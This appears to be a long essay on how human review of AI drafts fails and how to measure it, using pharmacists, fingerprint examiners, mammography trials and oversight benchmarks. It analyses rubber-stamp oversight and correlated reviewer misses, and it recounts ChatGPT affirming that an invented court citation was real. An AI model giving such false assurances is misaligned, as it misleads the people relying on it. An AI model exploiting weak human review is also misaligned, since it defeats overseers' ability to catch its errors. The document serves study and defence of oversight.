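Engineers who estimate accident risk at nuclear power plants faced this problem decades ago, because safety often depends on one person noticing another's mistake. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) represented dependence as a continuum with five marked points and tabulated how often people miss errors when checking a colleague's work. The final version of the handbook appeared in 1983, and its method is known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction.

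*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the handbook's five equations. Each gives the probability that a person fails at a task when the task before it has failed. For the pharmacists, *p* is the second one's ordinary miss rate, 30%. The last column assumes that each pharmacist withholds every draft they flag and independently flags 5% of the correct drafts.

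| Dependence | Second miss rate after a first miss | At *p* = 30% | Wrong answers released, of 100 | Accuracy of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 30% | 9 | 98.9% |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 33.5% | 10.05 | 98.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 40% | 12 | 98.5% |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 65% | 19.5 | 97.7% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 30 | 96.4% |

One pharmacist working alone achieved 96.6% accuracy. Under complete dependence, adding a second pharmacist lowers accuracy slightly, because she catches no new errors and withholds about 43 more correct answers.

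Dependence multiplies the joint miss rate most when the reviewers are good. Two reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. They would miss about 6 in 10,000 at the low level of dependence and about 50 at the high level, because the equation for high dependence puts the second reviewer's miss rate at one half or more if the first has missed. A hospital that multiplies the miss rates of two excellent pharmacists could therefore underestimate their joint miss rate by a factor of about 50.

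Yang and Park show that all five equations are versions of one, in which the second miss rate is *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*. The degree of dependence, *a*, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. They point out that these values had no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The 19.5 errors in the table follow from a convention about what "high" means, so they should not be quoted as a prediction about pharmacists.

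The single equation has another use, because one can turn it round and estimate *a* from observed failures. If the first reviewer misses *w* errors and the second misses *m* of the same ones, then

*a* = (*m*/*w* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

Yang and Park applied this to students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate depends on only one or two trials in which a student failed at both actions, and the ordinary failure rate of 1 in 1,000 came from another method rather than the experiment. A student who was bad at everything would also tend to fail both actions, and the formula would count that as dependence even if the first failure had no effect on the second. The same student performed both actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about reviewers, but they do suggest that the fixed levels are too crude.

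### Errors that are hard for everyone

Two pharmacists who have never met can miss the same errors. Suppose that 100 drafts are wrong. Half contain obvious mistakes, such as a tenfold overdose, which any pharmacist catches 95% of the time. The other half contain subtle ones, such as a correct warning about the wrong drug in a family, which any pharmacist catches 45% of the time. Each pharmacist therefore catches 70% overall. Both miss 5% of 5% of the 50 obvious errors, or about 0.1, and 55% of 55% of the 50 subtle ones, or about 15.1, so about 15 errors get through.

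Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the general result in 1985 for software in which several separately written programs perform the same calculation and vote on the answer. If θ is the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a given error, the share of errors that two separate reviewers both miss is the average of θ² across errors. This equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of θ. In the example, that is 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525. The share both miss equals the product of their miss rates only if every error is equally hard to spot, which is unlikely for drug advice or almost anything else.

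Hiring more pharmacists would leave more errors than if pharmacists missed errors independently. With a third pharmacist, about 8 errors would remain, compared with fewer than 3 under independence. With a fifth, 2.5 would remain, compared with 0.2. Nearly all the remaining errors are subtle, so the errors in the released answers are mostly ones that pharmacists in general find hard to catch.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independence could explain. On some inputs, as many as eight failed. The experiment shows that keeping people apart is not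 enough to make their mistakes independent. It used one problem and student programmers, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is elsewhere.

### Measuring dependence in the hospital

The hospital can measure this by slipping 100 drafts that it knows to be wrong among the ordinary ones over several weeks, and having both pharmacists review them without seeing each other's verdicts. If each misses 30, and their misses are independent, they should miss about 9 of the same drafts. If they miss the same 15, the hospital can be fairly sure that the misses are dependent, because chance alone would produce 15 or more less than 1% of the time. The formula for *a* then gives about 29%, between the handbook's moderate and high levels.

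The hospital could use a second batch to test whether the pharmacists also influence each other. This time the second pharmacist sees whether the first has passed each draft. If the number of wrong drafts that both miss rises from 15 to 22, influence may have added the extra 7, but with batches of 100 a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need about 400 wrong drafts in each batch to be reasonably confident. The obvious source is the AI system's past mistakes, but the hospital only has the ones that somebody noticed. Those are likely to be easier to catch, so the test will probably make both pharmacists look more reliable than they are.

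The hospital could estimate the total number of errors without planting any, by comparing which errors two pharmacists catch, but this method assumes the independence that the hospital wants to test. If the pharmacists independently catch 70 errors each, and 49 of those are the same, simple proportion suggests 70 × 70/49 = 100 errors in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some fish and counting how many marked ones are in the next catch. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, the pharmacists' catches overlap by about 55, so the hospital would estimate 89 errors in total and conclude that both pharmacists had missed about 4. They actually missed 15. The estimate is too low because the pharmacists agree so often about the obvious errors, which leads the hospital to underestimate how many subtle ones they both missed.

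### Four examiners and one fingerprint

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and the Spanish police sent the FBI an image of a fingerprint from a plastic bag. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reports that the FBI's laboratory identified the print on 19 March as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and that agents arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left detention the next day, and the FBI apologised.

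A second FBI examiner verified the identification. The head of the unit reviewed both examiners' results and agreed, as did a court-appointed expert. If each of these four people had independently been wrong about one match in a hundred, all four would have been wrong about the same match once in a hundred million cases.

The prints were hard to tell apart, which accounts for part of the shared error. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, up to ten details in the print from the bag were broadly consistent with both men's fingers in position and in the number of ridges between them. The court's expert relied on eight details, most of them among those ten. The examiners had also found Mayfield through an automated search of a huge database. Such a search is designed to return the closest candidates, so if the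 true source is missing, it returns the people whose prints are most likely to fool an examiner. A member of the expert panel that the FBI convened told the investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one had started with a computer search. AI drafts may pose a similar hazard, because a language model's training favours text that resembles correct answers, so even its errors can look right.

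The examiners also reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. The first examiner charted 15 points of similarity, but five of them matched nothing on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous marks that he seems to have interpreted as details only after seeing Mayfield's print. A pharmacist who reads the AI system's answer before opening her reference book may likewise read an ambiguous entry as confirming that answer.

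It is harder to say whether the examiners influenced each other. The FBI's panel thought the later examinations were "tainted" by knowledge of the first conclusion, and one member worried that an ordinary examiner might not want to contradict a supervisor. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that this caused the error. The verifier declined to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning. But he was a retired examiner on contract whose work and pay did not depend on the first examiner, and he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. The investigators also thought it significant that the court's expert, who had no colleague to please, reached the same conclusion.

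That last point seems weaker than the investigators took it to be. The expert was under no pressure from the FBI, but he knew what it had concluded. In his account of the mistake, he says his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His agreement shows that someone outside the laboratory could make the error, but not that he would have made it without knowing the FBI's answer. The head of the unit admitted that his respect for the two examiners had biased his review.

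The laboratory's general record is also ambiguous. Any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier had to go to a supervisor or the unit chief, but the unit chief said he had not had to settle one since taking the job in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General says that the first examiners may have been careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that verification may not have been "serving as a significant screen". A hospital whose second pharmacist never disagrees with the first can't tell which of these explanations applies without planting some errors to see whether the second pharmacist catches them.

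One check did work. The Spanish police reported on 13 April that they did not think the print was Mayfield's, but the laboratory stood by its answer. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the laboratory should have found out the full basis for the disagreement and given the prints to a new examiner who had not yet taken a position. By then the laboratory had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist, and the head of the unit conceded that it might have been more sceptical about someone without that background. The FBI thus had a separate verdict but lost most of the benefit because the people who had made the mistake decided how much weight to give it.

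### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this practice in a children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

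Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses carried out some form of complete double-check for over 93% of these, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying what the dose should be and asking her to confirm it. Westbrook and colleagues call this a primed check. Where the policy applied, they found no significant association between double-checking and errors. Their best estimate was an 11% reduction in the odds of an error, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. Double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average.

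The study found no benefit from primed checks large enough to detect. It is sometimes taken to show that double-checking in general does not work, but it included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about those. Doses that nurses chose to double-check when the policy did not require it were less likely to contain errors. Nurses may check more attentively when they volunteer, but those who volunteer may also be more careful people, and an observational study can't easily separate the two explanations.

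### Reading the machine's answer first

An AI draft primes the pharmacist who reviews it in much the same way, so her misses may depend on the AI system's mistakes as well as on another reviewer's. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how errors in ChatGPT's advice affect doctors' diagnoses. They gave six written cases to 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a course on using AI. Half the doctors received ChatGPT's advice unaltered. The other half received advice with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the cases. The average diagnostic score was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 23 points. No group worked without AI,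 so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have scored alone, and doctors may behave differently on a ward than on written cases. Still, the errors lowered the doctors' scores despite their recent training in how such systems fail.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to make them reliable. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time and very experienced ones about 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 20% and 46%. A hospital that tested its reviewers only on correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made hardly any difference. The catch rate therefore has to be measured on wrong drafts that look like real output.

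### Review in name only

A second reviewer who does not look at the work will miss every error the first reviewer missed. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green criticised laws and policies that ignore this possibility. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which called for human involvement in automated decisions. He argued that evidence does not support the assumption that people can oversee such decisions. A requirement for oversight may then legitimise a flawed system without protecting anyone from it. He wanted institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them to do so.

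Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed, because operators also caught a machine's errors in some cases. They propose four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of her own actions and intend to reduce the risk. These conditions help to diagnose a review that exists only on paper. Replacing a pharmacist with a better one would achieve little if the new one also had 20 seconds per draft and no reference book, because she still would not know enough. It would also achieve little if the hospital routinely ignored pharmacists' objections, because the new one would still have what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", like the person in charge of a stop button that does not work.

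Four years after Green's paper, researchers still have no settled account of when oversight works. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that oversight can fail easily and that overseers can add errors of their own. They are most concerned about arrangements that create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm while leaving them unable to do so. For example, Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that several AI coding agents ask a person to approve or deny a command whose consequences that person can't realistically assess in the time available. If a rule counts only approvals, a person can satisfy it without understanding anything. But a one-word approval can also follow careful thought, so we can't tell whether a review took place from the fact that someone approved a command or from how brief the approval was.

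Some of the clearest cases come from courts, because a lawyer's signature on a filing is supposed to mean that someone has checked it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and got citations to six court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing without reading any of the decisions cited. The first lawyer had doubts about one of them and asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and it replied that it was. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. The citations had nominally been checked by two lawyers and a further query, but all three checks relied on ChatGPT.

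Adding more lawyers does not necessarily catch more errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers from two firms filed a brief in California that drew on AI research. About 9 of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. Apparently nobody at either firm had checked them. The court official who received the brief discovered the problem only when he looked up some citations he had found persuasive and could not find them, a search any of the lawyers could have made.

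### Judging before seeing the draft

If the draft primes the pharmacist who reviews it, she could answer the question herself before reading the draft. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, and she and the AI system are each right 90% of the time, independently. They agree on the right answer in 81% of cases and on the wrong one in 1%. If the hospital releases only the answers on which they agree, 98.8% of those are right. It must find another way to settle the remaining 18% of cases. In practice, the same questions are often hard for both of them, so the share of released answers that are right would be lower than 98.8%.

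Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice. In their experiment, 199 people chose how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. People relied on wrong advice less often under these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The participants were members of the public doing a small task online, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pharmacists. A more serious obstacle is that a pharmacist who answers every question from scratch saves no time by having the AI system. The remedy therefore makes sense mainly for dangerous questions, or for a sample that the hospital uses to measure how much the drafts sway her.

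### Hiding the first verdict

Keeping the first reviewer's verdict from the second prevents direct influence, and fingerprint research offers some evidence that this matters. Itiel Dror and colleagues (2006) gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints and told them it was the notorious false match from the Mayfield case. Each examiner had actually judged that same pair to be a match about five years earlier. This time, only one called it a match, three said the prints did not match, and one could not decide. The sample is tiny, but the same people judged the same prints both times, and it is hard to explain so many reversals without the misleading story.

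In a larger study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues (2011) had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints without knowing anyone else's conclusions. Five examiners declared false matches, but no two did so on the same pair, so a second examiner working blind would have caught every one. Blind checks would also have caught most of the true matches that examiners wrongly excluded. But false matches were so rare that the study could easily have missed the few pairs that nearly everyone gets wrong, and Mayfield's print may have been in such a pair.

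Blinding doesn't help with errors that every reviewer finds hard to catch. In the pharmacy example, about 15 wrong drafts still get past two pharmacists who never communicate. If the pharmacists' influence on each other had raised the number to 22, hiding their verdicts from each other would bring it back to 15, and the hospital would need another method to lower it to 9.

### Giving reviewers different information

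Reviewers with different information may find different errors hard to catch, and together they can then miss fewer errors than they would if their misses were independent. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed this in 1989, when they extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs written by different methods. Suppose the second reviewer catches 45% of the errors that are obvious to the first and 95% of the subtle ones. She still catches 70% overall, but now one reviewer is good at finding each group of errors, so only 2.75 of the 100 get past both.

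That example is idealised, but a hospital can move towards it. One pharmacist could check drafts against a reference book while the other checks them against the patient's record. The second check would catch a dose that is standard but wrong for a patient with failing kidneys. Giving both pharmacists the same book, training and list of common mistakes would make the second check less useful. The reactor study gives slight support to this approach. Yang and Park estimated less dependence between two actions when the operator performed them in different parts of the display, though they estimated more when the actions required different kinds of thinking.

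Asking the AI system to explain its draft adds less than it seems to, because the explanation comes from the source the pharmacist is supposed to be checking. Lumbroso cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. In later work with language models, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. A link to the relevant page of a drug reference therefore protects the pharmacist more than three fluent paragraphs of reasoning, if she follows the link.

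If a second AI model replaces the second pharmacist, the two models may still share errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A hospital that releases whatever two models agree on may therefore release the mistakes they share.

### Finding out whether anyone is reading

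None of these remedies works on a reviewer who approves drafts without reading them. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision include a statement, which someone else can test, of what would have changed it. A pharmacist might record that she passed a draft because the reference book lists no interaction, and that she would have withheld it otherwise. She could make this up, but unlike a bare tick, it gives a supervisor something to check against the book. Some problems won't be visible in individual records. Lumbroso mentions a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways even when risk scores were identical, and researchers could see the pattern only by combining many cases.

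Planting errors is a more direct method. At the end of its report, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General discusses reforms that include blind verification with decoy non-matches, so that a verifier can't assume every pair of prints in front of him is a match. In the hospital, ten drafts with planted errors would be enough to expose a pharmacist who reads nothing. She would approve all ten, whereas a pharmacist who catches 70% of errors would do so about 6 times in a million. The hospital only has to make sure it can intercept the planted drafts before a clinician acts on one.

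## Measuring the supervised system against its parts

Planting a few errors in the drafts can show whether a pharmacist reads them, but not how much her review improves the hospital's answers, or whether the hospital would do even better by dropping the AI system and giving her the questions. Finding that out requires measuring how well the AI system and the pharmacist each perform alone.

### One set of questions, answered three ways

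Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 past questions and asks a panel of specialists to decide the right answers. The AI system drafts an answer to every question, and the hospital keeps an unchecked copy of each draft. Pharmacists answer every question without seeing a draft. Pharmacists also review the drafts, with their usual reference books and time per question. The specialists then mark all 3,000 answers without knowing which method produced each one.

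All three methods must be tested on the same questions, because otherwise one could score higher just by getting easier ones. But a pharmacist who has already answered a question will remember it when she reviews the draft answer. Half of the pharmacists can therefore answer the first 500 questions unaided and review drafts for the rest, while the other half do the reverse.

Suppose the reviewing pharmacists do as well as the new pharmacist did when she replaced the drafts she flagged, so the number of right answers rises from 900 to 947. The table compares this with two possible results for the reviewing pharmacists working unaided.

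| Right answers out of 1,000 | Weaker pharmacists | Stronger pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 900 | 900 |
| Pharmacists alone | 920 | 970 |
| Pharmacists reviewing drafts | 947 | 947 |

The supervised system beats the AI system in both columns, but it beats the better of its parts only in the first. Beating the better part is usually called complementarity, the term used in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026). In the second column, the pharmacists did better without drafts, perhaps because wrong drafts swayed them. In that case, the hospital might still keep the review because it is quicker than answering from scratch, but it could not claim that the AI system makes the answers more accurate.

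Neither comparison shows whether the answers are accurate enough. If the hospital requires 95% accuracy, the supervised system falls just short at 94.7%, even when it is more accurate than both of its parts.

Small studies also tend to make the better part look better than it is. Suppose the AI system and the pharmacists are each right 90% of the time, and the hospital tests each on 100 questions. One will usually score higher by chance, and the higher of the two scores will average nearly 92%. A supervised system that is also right 90% of the time would then seem less accurate than its better part. The hospital can avoid this by using half of the questions to decide which part is better and the other half to compare that part with the supervised system.

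### How many planted errors are enough

A full comparison takes a lot of specialists' time. The hospital could instead measure the draft error rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and use them to calculate the accuracy of its released answers. Planting errors in the drafts, known as seeding, gives the catch rate directly, because the hospital knows how many wrong drafts the pharmacist was given.

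If the reviewer flags 70 of 100 planted errors, the best estimate of her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 78%. If 10% of ordinary drafts are wrong and she withholds every draft she flags, including 5% of the correct ones, the accuracy of the released answers could be anywhere from 95.6% to 97.5%. That estimate is precise enough for a hospital that requires 95% accuracy, but not for one that requires 97%. Planting 400 errors would narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 65% to 74%, but the second hospital still couldn't tell whether the released answers met its requirement.

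To measure the pharmacist's false-alarm rate, the hospital needs drafts that specialists have confirmed to be correct, because planted errors only test whether she catches mistakes. If she flags 5 of 100 such drafts, her true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. At 11% she would withhold 99 of every 900 correct drafts, compared with 45 at 5%. The accuracy of the released answers would hardly change, so the hospital could easily overlook the loss.

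Planting errors at a realistic rate takes a long time. With one planted error for every 50 ordinary drafts, the pharmacist has to read 5,000 ordinary drafts to encounter 100 planted errors. The hospital could save time by planting errors more often, but a pharmacist who keeps finding them may start to read more carefully than she normally would.

### Why a log of corrections is not enough

Most hospitals would have a simpler record, a list of the drafts that the pharmacist corrected. The list omits the errors she missed, so nobody can calculate her catch rate from it. Suppose she corrected 70 wrong drafts last month. Her catch rate was 93% if there were 75 wrong drafts in total, but 10% if there were 700. A month with fewer corrections is also ambiguous, because the drafts may have improved or she may have stopped looking.

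Specialists can estimate how many errors she missed by examining drafts that she passed. Suppose she passed 885 drafts, and the specialists find 7 errors in a random sample of 200. The 885 drafts then probably contain between 15 and 62 errors, which puts her catch rate between 53% and 82%. This range is wider than 100 planted errors would give, but it is based on real errors. If her catch rate on planted errors were much higher than the estimate from the sample, the hospital should suspect that the planted errors were too easy.

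Records of people helping an AI system are ambiguous in a similar way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at their tasks, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

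In an invented example, agents complete 60 of 100 tasks of that length, 27 alone and 33 with help. Their success rate with help available is 60%. Without help, it could be as low as 27%, if every intervention rescued a failing task. It could also be higher than 60%, if most of the help was unnecessary and some of it caused tasks that were going well to fail. To find out, the researchers would have to leave the agents alone on a random selection of tasks.

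Assisted and unassisted success rates should be reported separately. A manager whose staff will watch the agents as closely as OpenAI's researchers do can plan around the assisted rate, but one who wants to leave an agent running overnight needs the unassisted rate. OpenAI claims to have an automated "research intern" that works under human direction, and it acknowledges that the agents still need significant steering. Its published success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so they are too high if those tasks failed more often than the others.

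### Does the whole beat the better of its parts?

Many experiments have compared people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments, reported in 74 papers. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is small by convention. People working with AI did better on average than people working alone.

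Those two results are consistent if the AI system was often more accurate than the people using it. People would have gained from its advice but sometimes overruled it when it was right, so they ended up between their own level and the system's. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two where that was the person, and to fall short where it was the AI system. A pharmacist working with an AI system is therefore most likely to do better than either would alone when the system is less accurate than the pharmacist.

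The average compares each human-AI combination with the better of its two parts, which in some experiments was the person, so it does not show that human review makes AI systems worse. It also covers very different tasks. Ferrario and colleagues point out that it was negative for prediction tasks but positive for creative ones, such as producing text or images. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and tested older AI systems, so the average should not be used as a forecast for a hospital installing an AI system now.

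More recent work has largely kept this result but revised the explanation for it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the same 74 studies. Most of them gave participants little feedback, such as the right answer afterwards, that could help them learn when the AI system was wrong. Studies that did give this feedback showed tentatively better results. When people received feedback, explanations from the AI system were associated with gains over the better of the human or the AI system alone. Without feedback, explanations were associated with losses.

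This is a plausible reason to think the older average is too pessimistic, since a pharmacist who never learns which errors she missed can't adjust. But the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, and the reanalysis itself calls for experiments that vary feedback directly. A hospital that plants errors could run such an experiment cheaply by telling half its pharmacists what they missed.

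### Two ways of reading mammograms

Trials in hospitals more often compare one complete arrangement with another. The largest example, the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, software sent examinations with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

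According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. False positives did not rise significantly, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. Researchers needed a very large trial to establish the increase in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the detection rates were 6.1 and 5.1. That difference was not quite statistically significant, so the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined.

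The detection rate has the same weakness as the pharmacist's log, because it counts only the cancers that the radiologists found. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include those that screening missed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that interval cancers were 12% less common with AI support. The reduction was not statistically significant, and the trial was designed to show that the new arrangement was not appreciably worse. The paper also reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both arms.

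The interval cancers deserve more weight than the rise in sensitivity. Screening that finds 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women and misses 2.0 has a sensitivity of 71%. If it also finds another 1.4 that would never have caused symptoms, its sensitivity rises to 76%, but it still misses 2.0 and the interval-cancer rate stays the same. The trial thus gives good evidence that AI-supported reading misses no more cancers than double reading, and weaker evidence that it misses fewer.

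That conclusion applies to the whole arrangement, including the rule about who reads what. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists added. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the decision support. A clinic that bought the software but had one radiologist read everything would be using a different arrangement from the one tested.

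Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing the parts by comparing several ways of reading the same mammograms. One radiologist with the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the software alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. However, examinations that the software flagged went to a conference of radiologists, so even "AI alone" involved some supervision. The systematic review also gives a pooled result for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

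### A target, a rule and a reviewer

A hospital that cannot afford a trial may still want to know how much review would bring an AI system up to the accuracy the hospital requires. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Scale AI, propose a method for this in *READY or Not* (READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Their method assesses an AI system together with an oversight policy, which is a rule for when a person steps in.

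They tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one kind of audit, the system searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and says how confident it is. The oversight policy accepts verdicts at or above a chosen level of confidence and sends the rest to a reviewer. If *u* is the share of verdicts accepted unreviewed, *t* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then the reliability of the whole is

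*R* = *ut* + (1 − *u*)*h*.

Chatrath and colleagues used half of the cases to find the confidence cutoff that required the least review while beating the target by 5 percentage points. They then tested that policy, unchanged, on the other half, to guard against choosing one that had done well by luck. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. Across different targets, 95% of the policies chosen with the 5-point margin qualified on the new cases, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

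The table gives five of the results for a target of 76%. The last column is the lowest success rate among reviewers at which the system would still qualify.

| AI system | Right without review | Sent to a reviewer | Reliability of the whole | Lower bound | Reviewers must get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
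| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its confidence drops less reliably when it is wrong. Given one right and one wrong verdict chosen at random, Claude Sonnet 5 assigns more confidence to the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so a hospital cannot infer it from an ordinary test score.

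GLM-5.2 sends so few cases to reviewers that even perfect reviewers could not raise its lower bound to 76%. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualifies only because the policy sends every case to a person, so its 90% is the reviewers' success rate. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that rate instead of measuring it, and assumed it would be the same whichever cases reviewers received.

The assumed 90% success rate for reviewers may be too high, because they see the cases on which the AI system was least confident, and these may be hard for people too. GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if its reviewers got 88% right instead. With a fixed success rate for reviewers, *R* is a weighted average of that rate and the accuracy of the unreviewed verdicts. The unreviewed verdicts were never as accurate as the assumed reviewers, so no supervised system in the study could beat the reviewers. The results can show that review improves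 on the AI system alone, if reviewers are as good as assumed, but they could not have shown complementarity.

An assessor can still use the last column to turn a vague claim about human oversight into a requirement that a hospital can test, for example that its reviewers must be right on at least 67.7% of the cases that Claude Sonnet 5 escalates. The hospital should also tell users which verdicts someone reviewed, because the overall figure for Claude Sonnet 5 is 85.6% but only about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right. The 76% target is also modest. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems needed a person to review more than 90% of cases.

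### What a good record entitles an assessor to believe

Suppose the hospital now has a well-measured success rate for its supervised system. A regulator who cannot follow the AI system's computations still has to decide whether that success rate justifies believing the answers. Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced in 2018, extends process reliabilism to beliefs based on a computer's output, even when nobody can inspect every step that produced it.

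A success rate is only part of the evidence for a system's reliability. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) lists indicators of reliability that include technical performance, the sound use of scientific concepts, and scrutiny by the communities that depend on the results. It gives the example of a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. That score was a poor reason to trust the network, which used no theory or concept of criminality and scored well by matching features between two sets of photographs.

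In another of his examples, which is closer to the pharmacy, a system called NarxCare, which assesses patients' use of prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman as a drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A hospital could test such a system on 1,000 patients and record an excellent score if none of them had a pet's prescription in their name. Computational reliabilism gives the assessor a reason to ask how the system interprets prescriptions, as well as how often it is right.

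Durán is mainly concerned with an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that a single outrageous error can undermine a claim of reliability even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán replies that this depends on whether the error was random or systematic. If a second, independent run under similar conditions produces the same serious error, the fault is probably systematic, and the assessor should reconsider the claim. If the error was random, the process may still be reliable.

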